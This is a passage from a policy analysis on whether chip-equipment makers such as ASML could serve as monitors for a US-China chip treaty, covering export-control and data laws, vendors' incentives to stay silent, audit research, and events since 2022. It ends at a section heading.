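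Later versions of the bill were softer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, as the committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). An amendment dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching machine, leaving DUV lithography as the only equipment banned across all of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In June Baumgartner offered a version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives allies 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension, and requires a licence for servicing but does not tell officials to refuse it.

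The June text is ambiguous on that point, though. It also requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", right after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. This phrase could mean only that American and allied officials must apply the same standard, but a hostile administration could interpret it as applying the presumption of denial to servicing too. Officials could also submit their certifications and reports to Congress confidentially, so other treaty parties might never see the reasons for a decision that kept ASML out of a fab.

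The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The outlook for the MATCH Act shifted almost daily in early December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had warned that the proposal was too broad and might slip to the next year.

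Later that day a senior House Republican released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages that included the MATCH Act (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said that the Act was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy. The House could vote within days. It was unclear from the first reports how the new text treats servicing, which matters more to a monitor than the sales ban does.

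The Dutch government has lobbied against the Act since June. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden then backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which took the remarks from Politico.

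Beijing can take some comfort from this, since it shows that The Hague doesn't simply follow Washington. But Sjoerdsma is defending the Netherlands' right to decide what ASML may do in China, and he hasn't promised that it will always give permission.

The EU could do more than protest. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and the European Commission can add other foreign laws to the list. But this probably wouldn't keep ASML's engineers in Chinese fabs. Both versions of the MATCH Act let US officials act through the supply of essential components, and ASML gets light sources from San Diego. If ASML obeyed the EU, it could lose parts it needs for every scanner it builds.

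### Japan

Japan controls exports of chipmaking equipment through its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In July 2023 it added 23 categories, including lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection equipment, according to TrendForce. The Act also covers technical information, whether shared in a manual or over the phone. The trade ministry can require reports from exporters and inspect their premises and books. Like the Dutch government, it could make repairs very difficult by withholding licences for parts and technology.

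Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets ministries survey companies about the supply chains of critical products, including chips, and companies must make an effort to answer. A 2024 law on sensitive economic information, in force since May 2025, created security clearances for people who handle government-designated secrets. Leaking those secrets carries up to five years in prison. The law covers information that the government holds, so Nikon's own service records wouldn't become secret just because they were sensitive. But if the ministry shared classified suspicions about a Chinese fab with a cleared Nikon employee, that employee couldn't legally pass them to a treaty body.

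None of these laws has an equivalent of the American letter with a gag order. But Japanese ministries have long used administrative guidance, informal requests that companies are legally free to refuse. A toolmaker that depends on the same ministry for export licences has good reason to comply, and outsiders may never learn of the request.

### China

Chinese law gives the state wide access to data inside the country. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. Many of ASML's service staff in China work for a Chinese subsidiary, which has to obey both laws. The authorities could read the subsidiary's service reports, or tell an employee to leave something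 out, without ASML finding out.

China can also stop data from leaving the country. Under the Data Security Law, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to five million yuan and lose its business licence. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data "relating to national security and interests" as well as state secrets, but doesn't define those interests.

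In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added two regulations, according to Morrison Foerster. Decree 834, on supply chains, lets the authorities act against anyone who breaks Chinese law when investigating supply chains or collecting information about them in China. Decree 835 lets the government prohibit people from carrying out foreign measures that Beijing considers improperly extraterritorial, put foreigners who promote such measures on a Malicious Entity List, and conduct unannounced searches.

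The Chinese government used Decree 835 within weeks. The European Commission was investigating whether foreign subsidies gave Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners with state ties, an unfair advantage in Europe. The Commission reportedly required Chinese banks to disclose extensive information located in China. On 15 May, China's justice and commerce ministries determined that this demand was an improper exercise of jurisdiction and prohibited everyone in China from assisting with it. China was objecting to the request for records itself, as the EU had announced no penalty against Nuctech and the case did not involve sanctions.

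A treaty body would be in a better position than the Commission, because China would have agreed to its powers. But if Dutch or American officials asked ASML's Shanghai office for service records to check China's treaty compliance themselves, their request would look very much like the Nuctech one.

China might respond to the MATCH Act with a blocking order. On 2 May its commerce ministry issued the first such order under rules from 2021, prohibiting compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. The rules focus on foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with companies in a third country. An American ban on Dutch engineers servicing a Chinese fab would fit that description closely. The ministry could order ASML's Chinese subsidiary to ignore the ban, and ASML would face punishment under American law if the subsidiary obeyed.

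If the Dutch government imposed the ban, the 2021 rules would fit less well, because a Dutch law would be controlling a Dutch company. China could still use its Unreliable Entity List, which covers foreign companies that cut off Chinese customers without a commercial reason, and its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue those that carry out discriminatory measures. In May 2026 Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, sued Nexperia and its executives in a Chinese court for about $1.2 billion over the effects of the Dutch government's intervention. ASML could face a similar claim for obeying its own government.

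### An undeclared scanner in Shanghai

Suppose a treaty is in force but no party has changed its domestic law to match it. ASML sends a Dutch engineer to a fab in Shanghai to repair a declared immersion scanner. The engineer sees another scanner in the next bay. Its serial number isn't in China's declaration, and according to ASML's records it is in storage in another city. The engineer wants to report it to the treaty body.

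*Entering the fab.* Dutch law allows the visit if ASML has licences for any controlled parts and software the engineer brings. American law doesn't prevent it either, because the engineer isn't a US person and Dutch exports are exempt. If the original MATCH Act had been in force and the Netherlands hadn't matched its controls, ASML would have needed an American licence, which officials would have had instructions to refuse. Nobody would then have seen the second scanner, so a law meant to hold back China's chip industry would have helped China hide the machine.

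An engineer who came to fix one machine but writes down the location of a hidden scanner is collecting information. Decree 834 penalises this only if it breaks some other Chinese law, so the engineer's legal risk depends mostly on the Counter-Espionage Law. If the Chinese government hid the scanner, it will almost certainly treat the location as a matter of national security. Beijing has already penalised private investigators for much more ordinary commercial research. If the fab hid the scanner from Beijing too, the government might welcome the report, but the engineer can't know which is the case.

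China's ban on giving data to foreign judicial and law-enforcement bodies doesn't obviously apply to an email from China to ASML's headquarters, and a treaty secretariat isn't clearly a law-enforcement body. But China also restricts the export of what it classes as important data, and it could issue a prohibition under Decree 835 if it believed a foreign government was behind the request. An engineer who flew home and reported from memory would avoid most of the data rules, but the espionage law would still apply to that engineer on the next visit and to any Chinese colleague who had helped.

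No Dutch statute requires ASML to report to the treaty body, and none clearly forbids it. ASML's service contract with a fab may require confidentiality, but EU trade-secrets law accepts disclosures that national or EU law requires or permits, so a short implementing statute could remove that obstacle. A machine's serial number and address are unlikely to count as controlled technology, but a full set of its logs might. ASML would then need an export licence to send the logs to a secretariat outside the EU, such as one in Geneva.

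Dutch law doesn't clearly stop ASML from telling the Dutch intelligence services or the US government what its engineer saw before it tells the treaty body, or instead of doing so. The US Commerce Department could also subpoena the report from an American subsidiary that had a copy. American law doesn't generally require ASML to volunteer the information, but ASML might do so anyway because it needs American parts and goodwill.

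So no country's law requires the report. Dutch law permits it, and Chinese law quite possibly makes it a crime. A Nikon engineer would be in much the same position. The legal risk also depends on what the engineer finds. Confirming that a declared scanner is in its place reveals nothing that China hasn't already disclosed, but the state would call the existence of an undeclared scanner a secret. If the law were the only influence on what vendors reported, they would freely confirm declared scanners but mostly not report undeclared ones. The other parties should then trust ASML less when it reports no undeclared scanners, even if ASML and all its staff were honest.

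### What a treaty could change, and what a later law could undo

A treaty could remove many of these obstacles, though some remedies would last longer than others.

| Obstacle | Possible remedy in the treaty | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage charges against the engineer | Immunity for official acts | Refuse the next visa |
| Chinese limits on sending data abroad | Advance approval for a fixed list of facts, such as serial number, place and date | Classify the whole site as secret |
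| Refusal to license servicing | A standing licence for treaty visits | Pass a new statute, or withhold parts |
| Subpoenas for reports | Legal protection for the treaty body's files | Demand the vendor's own copy |
| Secret sharing with intelligence services | A ban on sharing, and collecting less in the first place | Break the ban, with little risk of discovery |

Chinese law already allows for such a remedy. The Data Security Law requires authorities to handle foreign requests for data according to the treaties China has joined, so Beijing could approve a fixed set of facts in advance without amending the law. American export rules also offer a precedent, a licence exception that covers inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear safeguards. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for vendors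 on treaty visits. Congress would have to amend the MATCH Act if it had passed the original version by then, because that version's only waiver extends the deadline for allies and doesn't cover individual visits.

American promises are the easiest to undo by ordinary legislation. The Supreme Court has held since the nineteenth century that a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. The United States would still be in breach of the treaty internationally, but ASML couldn't use the treaty to defend itself against the Commerce Department. Some treaty promises also have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and Congress can use that law to weaken them. The 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection in the United States that may threaten national security, an exception the convention doesn't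 contain. A Congress that disliked a chip treaty could weaken it in the same way.

The Netherlands would find it harder to break its commitment. Under its constitution, treaty provisions that bind everyone override Dutch statutes, including later ones. If the treaty itself said that vendors may make these visits and reports, ASML could ask a Dutch court to set aside a conflicting law. A promise that the minister would grant licences would be weaker, because ministers can revoke licences. The EU, which sets trade policy for its members, would probably also have to join the treaty or at least adjust its dual-use regulation. Japan's constitution requires the state to observe its treaties faithfully, and lawyers there generally rank treaties above statutes.

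China's constitution doesn't specify whether a treaty outranks a statute. Some Chinese laws contain clauses that give treaties priority, but the legislature can remove them. A foreign company would also have little hope of enforcing a treaty against the security services in a Chinese court. If China arrested an ASML engineer, the company would have to rely on the other treaty parties to respond.

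The treaty could still discourage parties from ending access. It could require several months' notice before any party changed a law, licence or visa policy in a way that stopped visits, and let the other parties suspend their own obligations in the meantime. These rules would work reasonably well against a statute like the MATCH Act, which Congress debated in public for eight months, but less well against an is-informed letter in Washington, an unpublished licence refusal in The Hague or a private warning to ASML's staff in Shanghai. To catch those, the treaty body would need a schedule of visits fixed in advance. It could then treat each missed visit as a possible breach and demand an explanation from both the vendor's home state and the inspected state.

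## What a financial stake does to a monitor's reports

No law obliges ASML to report an undeclared scanner, so its decision would depend largely on its interests. Its financial interests are the easiest to measure.

### What toolmakers earn in China

In October 2025 the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of an 11-month investigation of ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Customers in China paid these five toolmakers $38 billion for machines and services in 2024. That was 39% of the companies' combined revenue, and 66% more than in 2022. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the Chinese total.

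The committee asked the companies for its figures, and all of them cooperated. It added together financial years that end in different months, converted euros and yen at fixed rates and assumed the companies' numbers were accurate, so the total is approximate. It also wanted tighter export controls, which gave it a reason to stress how large the sales were. But it showed each company a summary of the relevant findings and took comments, so the totals are probably sound.

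Beijing might care more about how easily the committee got the data. ASML and Tokyo Electron are foreign companies, yet both gave American legislators records detailed enough to identify their top 30 customers in China. The records covered sales, not the location of machines, but a neutral monitor would have to rule out this kind of one-sided disclosure.

A vendor risks more by reporting a violation when the state owns its customers. If ASML reported a private fab, that fab could do little more than take its business elsewhere. A government that owns most of the customers can tell all of them to buy less, and under a treaty that government would also be the one being inspected.

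China's share of ASML's sales has fallen much more than the amount of money ASML earns there. China provided 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, or about €10.2 billion. In July 2026 ASML expected China to provide about 20% for the year, and it repeated that figure in October, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, published by the state-run Global Times. By then ASML expected total sales of €44–45 billion (金融界, *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向*, 2026), which puts its Chinese revenue for 2026 at roughly €8.9 billion.

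Press reports often give other percentages because they count only machines. By that measure, China's share was 33% for all of 2025, according to TrendForce. It fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Takshashila's *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026).

Servicing and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report. They cost €4.0 billion to provide, which leaves a gross margin of 51%, slightly below the 53% on machines. In the first nine months of 2026 they brought in €8.5 billion, more than in all of 2025. If China's share of this revenue matched its share of total sales, ASML would take in about €2.5 billion from servicing and upgrades there this year. The true figure is probably lower, because much of the growth comes from EUV scanners,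 which China doesn't have.

Tokyo Electron depended on China even more than ASML did. The committee's figures imply that the company's Chinese sales were about $5.8 billion in the 2024 financial year, and its results show that China provided about 44% of revenue. Nikon and Canon weren't part of the investigation. Chipmaking and display equipment provides a little over a quarter of Nikon's revenue. The division that includes lithography provides less than a tenth of Canon's, and Canon's accounts combine China with the rest of Asia and Oceania. Losing Chinese fabs as customers would matter less to Canon as a whole, but Beijing could also retaliate against its cameras and printers.

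### Which way the money pulls

A vendor has the most reason to keep quiet about violations in China if it still does business with the fabs a treaty body would most want to watch. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on US restriction lists, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. The three American toolmakers sold a combined $786 million. SMIC and the memory maker YMTC were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five.

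Export licences, by contrast, give toolmakers a reason to report violations. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker that the committee didn't name applied for 196 American licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. Officials approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. A company that needs the same office's permission so often will want to be on good terms with it. Reporting a violation, or at least not being caught hiding one, would help.

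The committee wanted to formalise this relationship. It recommended that toolmakers routinely inspect Chinese fabs to check that their machines were making only permitted chips. It also recommended putting tracking devices on suitable machines and having toolmakers report the locations to the US Commerce Department when they suspected a violation. A treaty would give toolmakers similar tasks, but under the committee's plan the reports would go to one government. If the United States adopted the recommendations before a treaty came into force, Beijing would have good reason to see every toolmaker's visit as an American inspection.

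A toolmaker could also gain by accusing a Chinese competitor or a fab that buys from one. The committee describes SiCarrier, whose subsidiary Yuliangsheng is developing a DUV scanner, as a major competitor of ASML in China. The Shenzhen government owns SiCarrier and two of the fabs that buy from all five toolmakers. If ASML accused one of these fabs of hiding a Yuliangsheng scanner, it would hurt both a rival and a likely buyer of that rival's machines.

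It is hard to tell how much ASML worries about this competition. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese lithography makers had made little progress and were no competitive threat, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The same week its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. Both statements can be true, but Fouquet's reassures investors and Dassen's is an argument against a bill that would reduce ASML's sales. Makers of etching and deposition machines probably have a stronger motive to accuse rivals, because Chinese suppliers have already taken much of that market.

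Which of these incentives is stronger depends on who else might find the violation. If American satellites or informants are likely to expose an undeclared fab anyway, a vendor does better to report it early and take the credit. If only the vendor's engineer has seen the machine, staying silent is much safer. Vendors are therefore most tempted to stay silent when a treaty body has no other source.

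### Tirole's bribed supervisor

The economist Jean Tirole modelled this temptation in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A factory owner employs a worker and a supervisor. Output depends on the worker's effort and on conditions the owner can't see, such as how well the machinery is running. When conditions are good, the worker can reach the output target with little effort and claim that conditions were bad. The supervisor sometimes gets proof that they were good. Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it.

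In Tirole's model, the worker will bribe the supervisor to hide proof that conditions are good, paying up to what the worker gains by pretending they are bad. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for producing the proof as the worker would pay to hide it. Since that is expensive, the owner also changes the worker's contract. When conditions are supposedly bad, the owner asks for less output than would otherwise be efficient and pays correspondingly less, so the worker gains less by pretending.

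Under a chip treaty, the treaty body is the owner, the inspected state is the worker and the vendor is the supervisor. Nobody has to hand over cash. The bribe is that Chinese fabs keep placing orders. In a simplified form, silence pays when

B > pF + R

B is the profit the vendor keeps by staying silent, p is the chance that others discover it knew about a violation, F is the penalty if they do, and R is any reward for reporting. Without a reward, the vendor makes more money by staying silent whenever B is greater than the expected penalty, pF.

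Here is the calculation for ASML, assuming that:

- its Chinese revenue is €8.9 billion a year, with the same 56% gross margin that it expects across the company in 2026, so that China yields about €5.0 billion of gross profit a year;
- China responds to a report by cutting purchases, and ASML can't sell the machines to anyone else;
- there is no reward for reporting, and ASML cares only about money.

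The penalty might be a fine of about €4.5 billion, which is 10% of ASML's annual sales and the maximum under EU competition law. A much harsher penalty would be to cut ASML off from American parts long enough to cost it a year's gross profit, about €25 billion.

| China's response to a report | Profit ASML loses | Chance of discovery needed to deter silence, with a €4.5 billion fine | The same, with a €25 billion loss |
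|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 5% less for one year | €0.25 billion | 6% | 1% |
| Buys 25% less for two years | €2.5 billion | 56% | 10% |
| Buys nothing for two years | €10 billion | No chance is high enough | 40% |

The most extreme threats on both sides are hard to believe. Chinese fabs can't replace ASML's scanners yet, so a two-year boycott would badly damage them. Cutting ASML off from American parts would also stop deliveries to Intel and to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. The middle row with an ordinary fine seems the most realistic case. In that case, the vendor would need to think discovery was more likely than not.

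The assumption about resale probably makes the temptation look too large, at least in 2026. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that demand for ASML's machines was outrunning its plans to expand production. Peter Wennink, Fouquet's predecessor, once said that if China were excluded, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", perhaps after a temporary hiccup. If ASML could recover half the lost profit from other customers, the chance of discovery needed in the middle row would fall from 56% to 28%. So a vendor is easier to trust during a boom. Silence would be worth more in a slump, or in a year like 2024, when China bought 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold.

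Whether a company reports a violation also depends on individual employees, who have interests of their own. An engineer's career or a regional manager's bonus may depend on one fab, and bribery in the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme for Iraq suggests that corrupting one employee would cost far less than €2.5 billion. A company can also avoid having to decide whether to report violations by not looking for them. If ASML told its engineers to pay attention only to the machine they had come to fix, it would rarely know of a violation and could rarely be punished for hiding one.

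### The Gujarat experiment

Tirole's model shows when a monitor would gain by hiding something, but not whether monitors actually do so. The best evidence that they do comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a field experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit from an approved private firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator.

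The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants by lottery and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent institutions visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

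Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

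Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement probably didn't come from the experiment attracting more honest auditors. But the researchers introduced the lottery, the central fund and the repeat checks together, so we can't tell from their results how well each would work alone. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its auditors, in 2015.

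### Bias without a bribe

The Gujarat auditors had an obvious commercial reason to please the plants. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether experts shift their judgment even when no particular answer earns them more. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review identical case files and assess the risk posed by the sex offenders in them. Some experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each met briefly with a lawyer posing as counsel for that side.

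The experts scored each offender on two standard scales. One measures psychopathic traits and requires a good deal of judgment, for instance about whether a person lacks remorse. On three of the four files, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores more than half a standard deviation higher on this scale. The other scale is mostly a count of facts, such as age and previous convictions, and the gap there was smaller but still present.

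For toolmakers, this suggests that bias depends on the question as well as on the monitor. Deciding whether a fab is using its scanners as it declared takes much more judgment than checking whether the scanner with a given serial number is in a room. An ASML engineer who felt loyal to a customer might judge the fab too generously, and one who saw the job as helping Washington might judge it too harshly, without either lying. Paying monitors centrally wouldn't remove this kind of bias, because the experts in the study showed it even though they had nothing to gain from either answer.

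### Audits of factories and cars

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, is an observational study of nearly 17,000 audits in which a private company checked whether factories supplying international brands respected labour standards. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the same factory before, and when the team had less training or experience.

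Nobody assigned these conditions at random, so other explanations are possible. Factories that pay for their own audits might be better run, for example, and factories might fix problems between an auditor's visits. The researchers adjusted for many differences between factories but couldn't account for all of them. The result on payment is still credible because it agrees with what happened in Gujarat. The result on repeat visits is more worrying for vendors, because their engineers return to the same fabs for years and need the cooperation of the people who work there.

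Competition among monitors can make the problem worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private test stations. Stations with more competitors nearby had higher pass rates, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, since those drivers could easily go elsewhere.

ASML's near-monopoly gives it less reason to be lenient than vendors with Chinese competitors have. A Chinese fab that resented an honest report from ASML couldn't currently buy an equivalent scanner elsewhere, but one that resented a report from Lam Research or Tokyo Electron could often buy its next etching machine from a Chinese supplier. ASML will have more reason to be lenient as Chinese scanners improve.

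### Where vendors differ from paid auditors

All of these studies suggest that monitors, even trained professionals, tend to write reports that favour whoever hires them. A vendor is in a similar position because the fab is its customer and can stop calling its engineers. But a vendor differs from the Gujarat auditors in ways that make some of the remedies much weaker.

The largest difference between an auditor and a chip-tool maker is that the toolmaker earns its money from machines rather than audits. In Gujarat, a central fund could replace the whole fee that a plant would have paid its auditor. Suppose a treaty body paid ASML €50 million a year for its reports. This would cover the cost of the work and stop fabs from bargaining over the fee, but it would equal only about half a percent of ASML's Chinese revenue. ASML would still have almost as much to lose by reporting a violation as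 before.

A state would also put much more pressure on a monitor than an Indian plant would, because it has more to lose. A plant that failed an audit risked fines or closure, while a state caught with an undeclared fab might lose the treaty and face an arms race. The Gujarat auditors measured pollution at plants they knew about, but the most serious violation of a chip treaty would be at a site nobody had declared. None of the experiments tested whether monitors report what they come across by accident.

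In other respects, a vendor has more reason to be honest than an auditor. ASML's reputation is worth far more than a small audit firm's, and it needs customers and licences in several countries that would object to a cover-up. Its reports on scanners would also be easier to check than readings of air pollution.

### Which remedies a treaty could copy

*Repeat checks* carry over best. Suppose an independent team revisited a random fifth of the sites where vendors had reported, and always found what the engineer could have seen. A vendor that failed to report the same undeclared scanner on five visits would then have a 67% chance of being caught, above the 56% needed in the middle row of the table. This assumes that the scanner stayed where it was and that the treaty body could tell deliberate silence from an honest oversight. Asking engineers to record the serial number of every scanner in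 the rooms they enter would help the body tell the two apart, because a missing number would be easier to attribute to concealment.

Economic theory also supports combining an informed monitor with an independent one. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée extended Tirole's approach in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) by adding an external auditor who costs more but can't be bribed. They found that occasional external audits can be worthwhile to keep the internal auditor honest. A treaty body could likewise use vendors for routine reports and save its own inspectors for spot checks.

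Tokyo Electron could provide a cheaper cross-check on ASML. Fabs usually connect a scanner directly to a coating and developing machine, most often one of Tokyo Electron's. If the company's records showed one of these machines in use where ASML had reported no scanner, inspectors would know where to look. But both companies sell to the same state-owned customers, so both might leave the same site out of their reports.

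*Random assignment* works less well because a treaty body has hardly anyone else to assign. It can't give an ASML scanner to a rival vendor for a year. It could, though, choose the engineer by lottery, drawing mostly on staff based outside China whose pay didn't depend on Chinese sales. This would weaken personal ties and make bribery harder to arrange in advance. But the engineer would still work for the vendor, and fabs would lose some of the benefit of having people who knew their machines.

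*Central payment*, Tirole's reward (R in the formula), would have to cover lost business as well as the cost of reporting. In the middle row of the table, the treaty parties would need to promise ASML up to €2.5 billion, and a reward that large could tempt a vendor to make false accusations. Tirole avoids this problem by assuming that the supervisor can't forge evidence. A treaty could come close to that assumption by paying only after independent inspectors had confirmed the violation, and only for orders the vendor had lost.

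The parties could instead forbid retaliation and treat a sudden drop in orders as a separate violation. That would be hard to enforce, because a government could easily pass off retaliation as a normal change in demand. China's share of ASML's machine sales nearly halved between two consecutive quarters when there was no treaty report to retaliate against. Long-term service contracts would give some protection, because a fab that had already paid for several years of maintenance would save nothing by turning the engineer away.

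## How toolmakers and governments have behaved since 2022

Events since 2022 are more direct evidence of how a vendor would behave as a monitor than its legal duties and profits are. American rules made vendors withdraw their staff from Chinese fabs within days. Two journalists reported that ASML had offered to inform on its Chinese customers, which ASML denies. The US government declined to take ASML's word about where its most advanced machines were. China punished several foreign companies for helping other governments act against Chinese firms. There was no treaty in any of these cases, so they are only a rough guide to how companies and governments would behave once China and the United States had both agreed to monitoring.

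### October 2022: five days' notice

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department published new controls on chipmaking in China. A ban on Americans supporting advanced Chinese fabs took effect on 12 October. The Wall Street Journal reported that by then KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting the machines they had installed at YMTC in Wuhan, paused new installations and begun to pull out staff based there. On 12 October ASML told its American employees to stop serving any customer in China, directly or indirectly, until it had worked out which fabs the rules covered. The instruction applied to US citizens, green-card holders and foreigners living in the United States.

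Nobody disputes these basic facts, though it is unclear how many people left or how long each fab went without service. They matter most for the test of whether one side can end access on its own. A treaty body that relied on KLA's engineers to check machines at YMTC would have lost them in under a week, and China would have had no say in the decision. It would have kept more of its access through ASML, whose non-American engineers could keep working. This is a reason to staff treaty visits with people from several countries.

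ASML's instruction also went further than the law. The rules covered only advanced fabs, but ASML's American staff had to stop work for every Chinese customer while the lawyers read the text. A company that faces heavy penalties has good reason to be this careful, so under a treaty, an ambiguous new rule could interrupt visits that it didn't forbid.

The withdrawal also treated similar fabs differently. Within days the Commerce Department gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year authorisations that let their fabs in China keep receiving equipment and support. Samsung's memory fab in Xi'an could keep its American suppliers, but YMTC's in Wuhan could not. If those suppliers had been monitors, they would have failed the test of equal treatment, as ASML would under the MATCH Act.

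### The informal sales limit and the alleged offer

In January 2023 the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict exports of ASML's better DUV scanners. The Dutch rules took effect only in September, and some shipments could continue until the end of the year. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the two governments secretly agreed that customers outside China would get priority for immersion scanners, to prevent a rush of Chinese purchases in the meantime.

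The agreement failed. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24% in the second quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, partly because demand elsewhere was weak. But at Applied Materials, China's share of revenue fell for a second year, to 27%, according to the trade journal AJOT. Late in the year, American officials asked ASML to immediately halt some scheduled shipments to China. The Dutch government then withdrew part of a licence for two immersion models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

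Whether ASML broke a promise, and what it offered to do afterwards, is still disputed. *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"; Baazil and Koc, 2025) draws on the notes of two journalists who covered ASML for Bloomberg. According to a summary in Tom's Hardware (*ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*), Baazil and Koc write that Peter Wennink, then the chief executive, sold more machines to China than the informal limit allowed. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, reportedly told Wennink that the government felt misled and humiliated and that the company had to regain Washington's trust.

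The United States was also pressing for a ban on servicing in China. Wennink reportedly proposed instead that ASML keep servicing the machines and have its engineers report on what Chinese fabs were developing. The book's best-known phrase, that ASML could be "Washington's eyes and ears in China", comes from a senior American official, not from anyone at ASML.

ASML rejected both allegations on 20 November 2025. Its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". ASML said the same of any claim that it had knowingly broken, or would knowingly break, an agreement with the Dutch, the Americans or anyone else. It had also told Baazil and Koc in writing before publication that the book was highly inaccurate.

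Nobody has published a document or produced a named witness that would settle the matter. Baazil and Koc spoke to more than a hundred people on condition of anonymity. They say that every important revelation rests on several sources, never all from one side. That is a serious standard, but readers can't check whether it was met, and officials who were angry with ASML may have described its conduct unkindly. ASML denied the story on the record, and a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors. But it also has a strong reason to deny the story even if it is true, because admitting it could lose the company its Chinese business and expose its staff there to espionage charges.

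The two accounts of the sales limit may conflict less than they appear to. The secret deal was between governments, and the Dutch government permitted the extra shipments, according to The Japan Times. ASML could therefore have sold far more than Washington expected without breaking any commitment of its own. Whether it broke one depends largely on exactly what Wennink had promised Rutte, which neither of them has published.

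A similar misunderstanding could be behind the alleged offer. Opponents of a servicing ban, including the engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein, now argue openly that the West would lose valuable knowledge about Chinese fabs under a ban. If an ASML executive made this argument in a private meeting in 2023, the executive might have meant it as a warning, and an American official might have heard it as an offer. This is conjecture, but it would explain how both sides could sincerely believe their own version.

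If the allegation is true, ASML was willing to fail the test of no private disclosure to keep its service business, before any law required it to share anything. Beijing can't rule the allegation out even if it is false. The records that five toolmakers gave to Congress are better evidence of one-sided disclosure because the companies don't deny handing them over, though a list of customers is much less sensitive than an engineer's notes from inside a fab.

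ASML describes its role more narrowly in public. In December 2025 it sent a written reply to Nieuwsuur, a Dutch news programme that had reported critically on its Chinese sales. It said suppliers can't judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should be subject to export controls, because national security is a matter for governments (ASML, 2025). A treaty body could accept that position. It would need ASML to report where a scanner is and whether it is running, and could leave others to decide whether the scanner's owner has broken the treaty.

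### Washington and the 340 EUV machines

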